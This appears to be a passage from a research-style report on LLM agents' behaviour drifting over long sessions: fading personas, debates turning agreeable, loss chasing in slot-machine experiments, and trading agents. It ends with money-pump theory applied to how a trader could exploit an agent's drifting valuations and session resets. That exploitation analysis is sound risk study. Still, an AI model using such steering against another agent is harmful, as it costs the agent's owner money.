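A company can also tell its agent to be blunt or distant, but the agent may drift back to its default style. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tested this with 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each. The same user messages were replayed to three models, each with a sarcastic prompt, a cold prompt and no style prompt, and a judge model scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. The table gives the average distance between a styled reply and the same model's default reply to the same message.

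| Model | Assigned style | Distance, early turns | Distance, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | Sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cold | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | Cold | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cold | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Sarcasm faded by more than half in two models and hardly at all in Gemini. The cold style, which is closer to what a purchasing department might ask for, faded in all three models, but only by 15% to 28%. Both styles faded faster in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in conversations about entertainment.

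Pattern continuation alone would have the opposite effect, since each sarcastic reply gives the model another example to follow, so something else must counteract it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one possible explanation, *attention decay*, in which the system prompt has less weight in the model's computation relative to everything else as the conversation grows, and the model returns to its default persona. The set-up may also have contributed. Reani and colleagues managed long conversations with a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest messages, so the model probably had fewer early examples of the style to copy in its late replies.

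Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found similar fading in seven models. It was worst in conversations with a task to complete, and a negotiation is one of these. If low agreeableness keeps an agent from conceding, and the default assistant is more agreeable, then an agent told to drive a hard bargain should concede more as the session goes on. Each step in this argument has some support, but nobody has tested the whole argument. An instruction about a number, such as a limit of $100, may well outlast an instruction about tone.

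### Debates turn agreeable

When two agents negotiate, each writes half of the other's conversation history. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied this in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. A judge model rated the agreement expressed in each turn from 0 to 1. When a model debated a copy of itself, average agreement ranged from 0.12 for Grok 4.1 to 0.84 for Nemotron 3 Nano.

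Ko and Geiping also had each model fill in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral, and GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 held an extreme position throughout, even when its replies came to resemble those of the other side. A model's manner and position can therefore change separately, a possibility that ContextEcho does not rule out.

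Models also differed in how much they adopted their partner's writing style. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27 on a scale where 0 means that a model's last turn reads as it does when the model debates itself, and 1 means that it reads like the partner's writing.

Agreement can spread without much persuasion. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents debated for up to twelve rounds, and agreement became more common over time. But the groups mostly settled on an answer that two of the three agents had given at the start, and few agents changed their answers in later rounds. A supplier who reads "that's a fair point" at message forty as a sign that the buyer is about to give way could easily be wrong. The buyer would also lose money by giving way, which an agent in a debate would not.

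### The measurement nobody has made

No study of persona drift has yet measured a reservation price. Gilg and colleagues measured choices, but they assigned the personas by prompt. Ding and colleagues followed personas through conversations, as did Lu and colleagues, but neither group asked the models to choose between options. Lu and colleagues list preferences and values as topics for future work.

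The missing experiment is simple. Researchers could offer copies of the purchasing agent a range of prices, as in the test described earlier, and score its manner separately. If the manner shifts but the acceptance rates don't, only the way the agent talks has changed. If both shift, researchers could cap the agent's position on the Assistant Axis to test whether the persona is responsible. If it is, the rates should move back towards their starting point. With an open-weight model, researchers could also read the preference vector mid-session without asking the model anything. They would need to check it against the model's actual choices, since Gilg and colleagues found that a vector fitted to one persona's choices is somewhat biased towards that persona.

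## Risk-taking after wins and losses

The results of an agent's earlier decisions in a session may change how much risk it takes. A purchasing agent that has overspent on its last two orders might gamble on a cheap but unreliable supplier to get back within budget, or it might become more careful. Either change could be sensible, because the agent has less money left. The change is drift only if an agent with the same money and information, but no history of overspending, would choose differently.

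### The same balance by two routes

Suppose two agents each hold $80. One started with $100 and lost $20, and the other started with $60 and gained $20. Each can now bet $10 on a slot machine that pays $30 with 30% probability. Either agent would have $100 after a win and $70 after a loss, and the bet loses $1 on average.

An agent that cares only about its final balance compares $0.3\,u(100) + 0.7\,u(70)$ with $u(80)$, where $u$ is the value it places on a balance. This comparison doesn't include past wins and losses, so two agents with the same $u$ make the same choice. Their bets can still change with their wealth. An agent that always stakes 5% of its balance bets $5 when it has $100 and $4 when it has $80, whether it reached $80 by winning or by losing.

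Risk-taking is *path-dependent* if it depends on how someone reached their current position as well as on the position itself. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of human choice, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, such as the amount they started with. In an invented example, a gain of $z$ dollars is worth $\sqrt{z}$ and a loss of $z$ dollars is worth $-2\sqrt{z}$.

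| Agent with $80 | Reference point | Value of declining | Value of betting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost $20 | $100 | −8.9 | −7.7 | Bets |
| Gained $20 | $60 | 4.5 | 4.1 | Declines |

The agent that lost money takes a bad bet because a win would bring it back to exactly $100. This is *loss chasing*, taking more risk after a loss to win the money back. The *house-money effect* is a greater willingness to gamble after a win, as if the winnings still belonged to the casino. The function above doesn't produce this effect, since the agent that gained money declines the bet. Explaining it requires a further assumption, for example that losing recent winnings hurts less than losing one's own money.

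Losses can also carry information. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models a card game with hidden payoffs, in which two of the four decks lost money in the long run. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and four of them reacted more strongly to penalties. Since a model that moves away from a deck that keeps losing is learning, a test that separates path dependence from learning has to state the odds and keep the balance equal.

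### Six models at a losing slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models a slot machine with the odds from the example above. They use "addiction" to mean betting that matches clinical criteria for problem gambling, and they make no claim about cravings. Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. Each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average, so stopping at once gives the highest expected balance. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and another 1,600 in which it could bet anything from $5 to $100. The researchers also varied the prompt by adding any combination of five elements, such as the win rate or a request that the model set its own target.

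Three indicators describe the betting. Let $r_t$ be the bet in round $t$ divided by the balance, and $n$ the number of rounds with a bet. Let $L$ be the set of losing rounds after which the model bet again, and $m$ its size.

$$I_{\text{BA}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\min(r_t, 1), \qquad I_{\text{LC}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\in L}\max\!\left(\frac{r_{t+1}}{r_t} - 1,\; 0\right), \qquad I_{\text{EC}} = \frac{\#\{t : r_t \ge 0.5\}}{n}$$

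Betting aggression, $I_{\text{BA}}$, is the average share of the balance that the model stakes. Loss chasing, $I_{\text{LC}}$, is the average relative rise in that share after a loss, with any fall counted as zero. Extreme betting, $I_{\text{EC}}$, is the fraction of bets that put at least half the balance at risk. All three were higher, and bankruptcy was more common, when the models chose their own bets.

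| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets (%) | Bankrupt, free bets (%) | Bet again after first loss, $10 bets (%) | Bet again after first loss, free bets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 72.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 | 91.6 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 21.3 | 68.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 20.5 | 89.0 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 6.3 | 73.5 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 5.4 | 81.8 | 98.0 |

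With free bets, the share of the balance at stake rose by 58% on average after one loss and by 28% after one win. These look like loss chasing and the house-money effect, but both figures need correcting. With $10 bets the share also rose after a loss, by 10%, simply because the balance had shrunk. This arithmetic has a larger effect on larger bets. If a model stakes a share $r$, loses, and repeats the same bet in dollars, its share rises by $r/(1-r)$, which is 11% for a bet of a tenth of the balance and 43% for a bet of three tenths. The models staked roughly three tenths on average when they could choose. (That average includes all-in bets, which leave nothing to bet after a loss, so the right correction is probably smaller.)

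The change in balance can't explain the rise after a win, because a win makes the same bet a smaller share of the balance. But the score counts falls as zero, so random variation alone makes it positive. A model that staked either 10% or 20% of its balance at random, regardless of wins and losses, would double its share in a quarter of rounds and score 25%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the effect of the shrinking balance and interpret $I_{\text{LC}}$ as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss. They report no baseline for random variation.

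### Larger bets or the freedom to change them

Unlike $10 betting, free betting lets the model bet more, choose its bet, and change it after seeing the result. Lee and colleagues separated the effects of these freedoms by testing LLaMA 3.1 8B under four betting rules, each allowing one more freedom than the rule above it in the table.

| Betting rule | Placed any bet (%) | Average bet | Bet again after first loss (%) | Average rounds | Bankrupt (%) |
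|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets every bet at $70 | 61 | $67.8 | 18 | 1.0 | 2 |
| The model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 87 | $36.6 | 45 | 1.9 | 5 |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 97 | $30.9 | 100 | 15.9 | 85 |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 96 | $31.1 | 100 | 15.1 | 80 |

Larger bets can't be the cause of the bankruptcies, because LLaMA went bankrupt most often under the rule where it bet least per round. Letting the model choose its bet also made little difference unless it could choose more than once.

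The same pattern appeared in three other models when the researchers gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to stake the maximum every round, and the other could stake any amount up to it. The group with a choice went bankrupt 7 to 45 percentage points more often at every maximum from $10 to $70. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, staked an average of $64.5 a round under the fixed $70 rule and went bankrupt in 20% of games. When it could choose its stake, it averaged $47.9 a round but played twice as many rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games.

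Playing more rounds also means staking more in total, so Lee and colleagues compared the groups once each had staked the same amount. The gap narrowed but stayed in the same direction in all 24 comparisons. By the time Gemini had staked $100 under the fullest prompt, it had gone bankrupt in 26% of games with a choice and 12% of games without one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting is dangerous because it lets the model choose its bet after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens. Their LLaMA results fit a simpler explanation at least as well. When LLaMA could change its bet, it placed a bet in 97% of games before losing anything and bet again after every first loss, so the loss hardly changed its willingness to play. When its bet was fixed, a first loss usually made it stop. Being able to change the bet seems to have kept the first loss from deterring LLaMA. Continuing to play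 is enough to ruin a player on a machine that loses money on average, but it doesn't show that losses increased the model's appetite for risk.

The models' written responses are more direct evidence of loss chasing. Phrases about recovering losses became more common with free betting in five of the six models. In a related investment game, Claude 3.5 Haiku had $66 left and wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100, so it needed to gain $34. Like the agent in the first example, it used its starting balance as the reference point. However, keyword counts are a crude measure, and nobody checked these against human readers' judgments.

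The reference point could also move up. In the investment game, asking models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models then raised a stated target during play in 25% to 37% of games, and a player can't use a target that keeps rising to decide when to stop.

Bankruptcy rates depended heavily on the prompt. In the equal-maximum test, neither GPT model went bankrupt when the prompt had no additions. With all five additions, a $70 maximum and a choice of bet, the two models went bankrupt in 40% and 56% of games. In a separate run, telling models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best reduced bankruptcies when they could choose their bet size, from 82% to 47% for LLaMA and from 32% to 2% for Gemini.

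All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The most dramatic figures come from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that few businesses would now use to manage money. These figures show that a language model can fail in this way, but they are little evidence of how common the failure is in the models companies use today.

### Gains and losses that the model only reads about

Researchers can also study the effect of past results by describing them to a model, as Walsh and Barkett (2026) did in *Representation Without Control* to test the *realisation effect*, a pattern in human gambling. A loss is on paper while the position is open and realised once the money has changed hands. As they recount, the economist Alex Imas found in 2016 that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. A paper loss leaves a chance of breaking even, whereas realising it closes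 the mental account and resets the reference point.

In one study, 25 models read short stories about a gain or loss, either on paper or realised, and then gave a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The stories changed the models' answers, but not in the same pattern as people's. Models bet more after larger realised losses, where people would have bet less. Large paper losses raised bets, and small ones lowered them.

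The comparison isn't quite a test of the realisation effect, because the regressions didn't directly compare a paper loss with a realised loss of the same size. They compared realised outcomes with a small realised loss, and paper outcomes with breaking even on paper. A story about a larger loss also contains a larger number, which could raise the bet through anchoring. Walsh and Barkett suggest that numeric anchors may dominate these answers.

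They then looked inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. They averaged its internal activity over stories with realised outcomes and subtracted the average for stories with paper outcomes. The resulting direction correctly told the two kinds of story apart in 91% of new pairs. But pushing the model's activity along this direction did not reliably change its bets. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "realised" or towards "paper".

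Gemma's activity distinguished paper from realised outcomes, but the researchers found no sign that its bets depended on that distinction. The null result covers only one layer of one small model. It may also reflect how they built the direction, because Lee and colleagues had mixed results with similar methods. One of their directions, which predicted bets from a sparse set of internal features, had no effect on betting. Another, built from the difference between bold and cautious rounds after adjusting for the balance, did control betting. Removing it from Gemma 2 9B's activity cut the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%.

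### Described and played histories

Past bets can affect a model only through the text in its context, so the slot-machine models read about their losses, just as the models in the other study did. The slot-machine prompt that Lee and colleagues publish lists every earlier bet and result and adds a line such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses," but it contains none of the model's earlier reasoning. A fresh copy of the model given the same prompt would have the same probabilities for its next bet.

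The text itself still differs, because a played history has many rounds and shows a pattern of bets that the model can continue. If the agent keeps its full transcript, the history also contains its own statements, such as a resolution to win back $34, which add the consistency pressure described earlier. Simple imitation seems to explain little. Lee and colleagues added a sample game to the prompt in which a player either raised the stakes or stayed cautious, and it had a clear effect in only one of six combinations of closed model and betting rule. In that combination, Gemini with free bets, the bankruptcy rate was 52% after the escalating example and 21% after the cautious one.

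Researchers can assign a described loss at random, but in a game the model actually plays, its losses depend on its own bets. Games with bolder betting produce large losses more often, so comparing bets after large and small losses partly compares bold games with cautious ones.

To separate the effect of having lost from the effect of having less money, researchers could write two transcripts with the same odds, bets and final balance of $80, one starting from $100 and the other from $60. They could then ask many copies of a model for the next bet. Neither team did this, so the slot-machine results can't fully separate the two effects.

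### Newer models in games and markets

Current models may be less prone to such effects, because many of them calculate expected value. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, which is risk averse. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at about 9.5, the score a model gets if it switches to the sure amount once that amount reaches 10. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed across dozens of rewordings. A model that consistently maximises expected value wouldn't play the slot machine at all, whether it had just won or lost.

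Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with an indifference point that moved by up to 1.5 tokens. The largest shift came from showing it all eleven sure amounts in one context instead of separately. This makes it the most interesting of the four models to test after real wins and losses. Mikaelson and colleagues did not run that test, since their models made isolated choices with no earlier results.

In repeated games, risk attitudes look fairly stable. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play poker in 30 sessions of 100 hands each. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands and the most cautious models about 18% to 23%, and these differences were larger than the variation between sessions. When the researchers gave one player a smaller stack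 of chips, most models became more cautious. This was a response to wealth and doesn't show whether models chase losses, because the player had not lost the missing chips. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) likewise found that most models kept their position relative to the others across three different tasks, including drone navigation and medical triage.

A described balance can have a much larger effect when it comes with an instruction about risk. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) told the older GPT-4.1 either that it had $50 and should take calculated risks, or that it had $10,000 and should avoid unnecessary ones. The "poor" player stayed at a slot machine for 37 rounds on average, and the "rich" one stayed for 1. The poor player's ratings of the risk barely changed as it played, so the assigned role mattered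 far more than the results.

Trading adds another form of path dependence, the *disposition effect*, which is the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The price somebody paid for a share doesn't help predict its future performance. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in simulated markets. An agent with a paper gain was 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller, and the effect remained after accounting for the agent's own price forecasts.

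Selling at a gain may have been partly sensible. The shares were worth 14 units, and Ouyang and Sui also used 14 as the purchase price of every agent's starting shares. For an agent that hadn't bought more, a gain therefore meant that the market price was above the true value, which is a good reason to sell. Prompts can also deliberately induce loss aversion. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), traders given strong or weak loss aversion differed in whether they kept their trading style after losses, broadly as the theory predicts, though the effect was weaker in DeepSeek.

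Newer trading agents sometimes take less risk after a setback. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), software reduced or blocked trades that broke a risk limit. After 28 such interventions, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its intended exposure from 1.28 to 0.80 on average, and GPT-5.5, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made smaller cuts. Some of this would happen anyway, because the software intervenes when exposure is unusually high, and such values tend to be followed by lower ones. A blocked trade also differs from a loss, which may be only bad luck, because it gives the agent feedback about the rules.

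Agents that write their own betting software can take the decision out of the conversation. One well-known formula, the Kelly rule, sets the share of the balance to stake at

$$f = p - \frac{1-p}{b}$$

where $p$ is the probability of winning and $b$ the profit per dollar staked. The slot machine has $p = 0.3$ and $b = 2$, so $f$ is −0.05 and the rule says not to bet. The stake depends on the balance and the odds, and the route to the balance doesn't enter. In *KellyBench* (2026), where models bet over a whole sports season, most agents staked a fixed amount, a fixed share, or a fraction of the Kelly stake. The failures it lists for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models don't include loss chasing. Three of Gemini's five runs still went bankrupt, since a steady staking rule offers little protection to an agent that misjudges its odds.

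The largest record comes from a live trading service whose agents mostly run on a Qwen model and mostly trade simulated money at real prices. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' *leverage*, or how far they multiplied their exposure with borrowed money. Users set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step added about 0.4 to their agents' leverage multiple. Differences between individual agents accounted for 60% of the variation. Nothing else that Barton and colleagues measured, including recent profit and loss, had a comparable effect. They give no estimate for profit and loss alone, so a small effect is possible.

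## When a changing valuation can be exploited

When an agent's valuations drift, a counterparty needs more than the drift itself to make money. Philosophers and economists worked out the other conditions, mostly in the second half of the twentieth century and with human bettors and shoppers in mind.

### A price that will predictably rise

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains on Saturday. A bettor who thinks rain is 50% likely should be willing to buy or sell it for $0.50. Suppose also that a trader knows the bettor will think rain is 70% likely by Friday, whatever the forecasts say in the meantime. The trader buys the ticket from the bettor today for $0.50 and sells it back on Friday for $0.70. The trader gains $0.20 whether or not it rains, because the trader no longer holds the ticket on Saturday.

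A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a bettor finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. It is *diachronic* if a trader offers the bets at different times. The philosopher David Lewis used a diachronic Dutch book to defend *conditionalization*, the rule that after learning B, your new probability for A should be your old probability for A given B. He proved that, in certain natural learning situations, a trader can make a Dutch book against anybody who follows a different rule. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Paul Teller publicised the proof in 1973 and credited Lewis, whose own version came out only in 1999.

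Honest learning changes prices too, but nobody can predict the direction from what the bettor already knows. If $e$ stands for each thing the bettor might learn, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(A \mid e) = \sum_e P(A \text{ and } e) = P(A)$$

so the average of the possible later probabilities equals the present one. For example, the bettor may think it equally likely that Friday's forecast will raise the probability of rain to 70% or lower it to 30%. A trader who buys the ticket today for $0.50 then gains $0.20 half the time and loses $0.20 the other half.

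This gives an *expected-posterior test* for exploitable drift, where a posterior is a probability after learning. The test compares today's price with the average of the prices the agent might set later. If the two differ, the price has a predictable direction, and a trader who knows that direction can profit.

The average must be based on information that both sides have. A supplier with a good inspection report can predict that showing it will raise the buyer's price, and the buyer is not wrong to respond to it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, excludes such cases because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. If friendly chat with no new information reliably raises the price, the buyer's valuation fails the test.

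### When the change is only possible

The change doesn't have to be certain. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection*, which asks people to trust their own future opinions. If $P$ is your probability now and $P'$ your probability later, it requires

$$P(A \mid P'(A) \le k) \le k$$

Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in five chance that its probability for A will fall to 1/2 or less. Even supposing this happens, it now considers A 75% likely, so it violates Reflection. Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* adapts an example from David Christensen to show how a bookmaker can profit. At the start, the agent pays 1 for a bet that returns 5 if the fall happens. It also pays 15 for a bet that returns 20 if A is true, with a refund if the fall doesn't happen. If the fall does happen, the bookmaker pays the agent 10 for a bet that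 returns 20 if A is true. Each price is fair or better by the agent's own probabilities at the time.

| What happens | Bet on the fall | Bet on A | Bet on A sold to the bookmaker | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability falls and A is true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| The probability falls and A is false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| The probability doesn't fall | −1 | Refunded | Not offered | −1 |

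In general, if the agent assigns probability $q$ to its price falling by $d$, the bookmaker can lock in a gain of $qd$, which here is one fifth of 5, or 1. The bet on the fall only makes the gain the same whether or not the price falls. Few real agents would sell bets on their own changes of mind, but without that bet the bookmaker still gains 5 if the price falls and loses nothing if it doesn't.

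*Diachronic Rationality* (Maher, 1992) argues that it isn't irrational to violate Reflection. Maher points out that if you expect to feel sure after ten drinks that you can drive safely, Reflection requires you to be sure now that you would be right. A sensible person wouldn't be sure, even though a bookmaker could make money from the difference between that person's sober and drunk opinions.

### From probabilities to preferences

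Similar arithmetic applies when agents trade things other than bets, as they mostly do. Suppose an agent owns an item that it values at $10. A trader steers the agent into valuing the item at $7 and buys it at that price. When the agent's valuation returns to $10, the trader sells the item back for $10. The agent then has the same item and valuation as before, but $3 less.

The trader's profit per cycle is

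$$G = n(\Delta - 2c) - s$$

where $n$ is the number of units traded, $\Delta$ is the shift in valuation, $c$ is the cost of each trade per unit, and $s$ is the cost of steering the agent through one cycle. With a shift of $3, trading costs of $0.25 and steering costs of $1, the profit on a single unit is $1.50. After 20 cycles the trader has made $30 and the agent has lost $60, six times what the item was ever worth to it.

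The preferences considered here are coherent at every moment and conflict only across time, whereas the usual money pump exploits preferences that are circular at a single moment. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) define a change of tastes as a later ranking of the remaining options that differs from the earlier one. They say that a consumer with changing tastes is in general open to a money pump. The exceptions include some pairs of rankings that lead to the same purchases as a single unchanging ranking, because a trader then has no inconsistency to exploit.

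If the valuation falls from $10 to $7 and stays there, the trader's gain is limited to $3 per item. The trader can sell the agent an item at $10 and buy it back at $7, but only once. Trading in steps as the valuation falls doesn't help. Selling at $10, buying at $9, selling again at $9 and buying at $7 still brings in $3, and the extra trades cost money. The total gain can still be large, because the same fall on 10,000 items is worth $30,000.

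A predictable change in price isn't always exploitable. A shop will pay more for ice cream in July than in January, and it benefits from a trader who buys its January stock and sells it ice cream in July. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrates the distinction with a glass of champagne on 26 September. Someone who values it because that day is his birthday will have consistent plans as the date approaches, but someone who values it more merely because the date is getting closer will generally depart from his plans, unless he discounts the future at a constant rate. So the expected-posterior test has to compare prices for the same delivery date. If the shop bids $10 in January for ice cream to arrive in July, and will predictably bid $12 in July with no news in between, a trader can profit at its expense.

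Economists estimate losses of this kind from shopping records. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains one such estimate, the money pump index, with an example. A shopper pays $11 for one basket when a second basket would have cost $8, so the first must have been worth at least $3 more to them. Later, at different prices, they pay $9 for the second basket when the first would have cost $7. A trader who supplied both swaps could have collected $3 and then $2, which is 25% of the $20 spent. Economists can't use the index to distinguish an inconsistent shopper from one whose tastes changed between the two purchases. The difference matters to a trader who hopes to repeat the swaps, because a shopper whose tastes have changed for good won't want to swap back.

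### How a reset completes the cycle

Steering an agent's valuation down and then up again may be difficult, but a reset can replace one of these two steps. Suppose a fresh copy of an agent values the item at $10 and long sessions reliably lower this to $7. The sessions have separate histories but share one account, which holds the agent's money and goods.

| Moment | Agent's valuation | Trade | Agent's cash since the start |
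|---|---|---|---|
| Late in session 1 | $7 | Sells the item | +$7 |
| Early in session 2 | $10 | Buys it back | −$3 |
| Late in session 2 | $7 | Sells the item | +$4 |
| Early in session 3 | $10 | Buys it back | −$6 |

Valuations drift in only one direction within each session, yet an exploiter can repeat the gain across sessions. The losses remain in the agent's account, but the agent has no memory of how they came about. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such arguments make sense only for an agent that forgets its past. That objection is fair for people, but an agent that starts every session with an empty history and no record of its earlier trades does forget its past.

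The purchasing agent in the running example buys parts and never resells them, so a supplier can't pump it in the strict sense. But each reset gives the supplier another chance to move it from $100 to $120, and whenever this works, its employer overpays by $20 per part on that order.

If several sessions run in parallel, the trader can buy from a copy of the model deep in one conversation and sell to a copy that has just started another, without waiting for the next session.

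### Two people with one bank account

Two copies with different valuations and a shared account resemble a married couple. Christensen based an objection on this comparison in 1991, and Rabinowicz develops it in *Money Pump with Foresight*. If a husband thinks rain is 50% likely and his wife thinks it is 70% likely, a bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from him for $0.50 and sell it to her for $0.70. Their joint account loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

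A trader can also exploit a couple whose preferences differ. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. The trader gives the wife y for x, then the husband z for y, then the wife x for z, charging a little each time. The couple end up with the x they started with and less money, although neither has circular preferences.

Rationality doesn't require spouses to agree about the weather, so a sure loss from their disagreement doesn't prove that either is irrational. It is hard to see, then, why a sure loss should prove that one person is irrational for holding different views at different times. Strotz had reached a similar view from economics, writing that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

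This is a good objection to using Dutch books to prove what rationality requires, but a company whose agent sells something at $7 and buys it back at $10 loses $3 whether or not the agent is rational. The comparison with couples also suggests a remedy, since couples can avoid such losses by making decisions about joint assets together.

### What the trader has to get right

To exploit a changing valuation, a trader has to predict how it will change. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* stresses that you are exposed to a Dutch book when you follow a rule fixed in advance, because the bookmaker can plan around it, and not when you merely change your mind after learning something, in whatever way. A language model comes close to having such a rule because its weights are fixed, and a trader with access to the same model could study the rule on copies.

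But a trader who doesn't know the model may steer its valuation the wrong way. In Jordan's experiments, the same opening request made one model more compliant and another less so. In the $10 example, the trader spends $1.50 on trading and steering to gain $3 if the valuation returns from $7 to $10 after the purchase. If it stays at $7, the trader can only resell at $7 and loses the $1.50. The scheme therefore breaks even when the chance of a return to $10 is 50%. A reset makes that return close to certain.

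The agent also has to keep trading with the same person on that person's terms. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) shows that in a competitive market without transaction costs, a sequence of trades cannot leave anybody strictly worse off except in special cases. The intuition is that if other traders know the item will fetch $10 tomorrow, they will bid more than $7 for it today. A later version (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) allows consumers any beliefs about their future behaviour but assumes their preferences are separable over time. Selden and Wei offer an alternative to that assumption. In a private negotiation, the agent may see only one bid, so competition protects it only if it asks for others.

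Finally, the shift has to exceed the costs. A trader pays for steering once per cycle but for trading on every unit, so steering costs protect the agent less as the number of units grows. With ten units instead of one, the profit in the example rises from $1.50 to $24, and the trader would still make $5 if steering cost $20 per cycle. If each trade cost $1.50 per unit, the scheme would be unprofitable at any number of units.

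### Foresight

The standard reply to money pumps is that an agent that foresees the trades might refuse one of them, and this works against the simplest pumps. Take an agent that owns x, prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, and knows that a trader will offer these swaps in turn for $1 each. Reasoning backwards, it sees that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with x and $3 less. It would rather have y and $1 less. It therefore accepts the first swap, which gets it something it prefers to x, and refuses the second.

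Rabinowicz found a way around this in 1997. After a refusal, his trader makes the same offer again, up to three offers in total. The agent will accept the last offer, whatever it holds, and it knows this. It can therefore foresee that refusing once would lead to two trades instead of three, leaving it with z and $2 less. It prefers having x and $3 less, so it accepts all three offers, knowing how it will end up.

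Backward reasoning is weak here because it assumes that an agent would keep trusting its own good sense even after a foolish choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption with a problem that ends as soon as the agent makes the choice backward reasoning recommends. In Gustafsson's version, the agent pays at the first step to keep what it already has, because it can see that refusing would lead to something it likes less.

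Gustafsson holds preferences constant throughout, so these pumps don't directly cover drift. Brian Skyrms's reply to the foresight objection, which Rabinowicz reports, does cover it. The agent whose probability for A may fall can still lose after refusing the first two bets, though refusal seems to defeat the book, if the bookmaker will offer to buy a bet on A after the fall in any case. The agent expects that it would then sell for 10 a bet it now values at 15. It gives this a one in five chance, so refusing the early bets leaves it with an average loss of 1. If the bookmaker adds a small reward to each bet, the agent does best to take them all, which replaces the average loss of 1 with a certain loss of 1.

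Similarly, an agent that foresees it will sell the $10 item for $7 and then buy it back for $10 should pay almost $3 today to prevent this. A persistent trader could charge for that protection without ever having to steer the agent.

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that such losses are a tax on having certain preferences and don't show irrationality, since the agent never picks an option that is worse than another available at the time. Rabinowicz agrees that they don't prove irrationality, and he blames them on making decisions one at a time. An agent that could decide on the whole series of trades at once would reject it, so he advises anyone who wants the convenience of deciding piecemeal to have stable preferences.

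### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen's answer was *resolute choice*. A resolute agent looks at all the outcomes it could reach, picks a plan that leads to a good one, and carries out the plan even when a later step looks unattractive. It would decide at the start not to sell for $7 and keep to that decision. As Rabinowicz describes McClennen's account, the agent doesn't have to force itself to do this, because adopting the plan changes how it values its later options.

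Rabinowicz doubts that rationality requires this. He regards resoluteness as a useful kind of self-control that people have in varying degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones. Under his compromise, *wise choice*, an agent considers only plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them. Gustafsson rejects resoluteness as a way to escape money pumps and assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still ahead.

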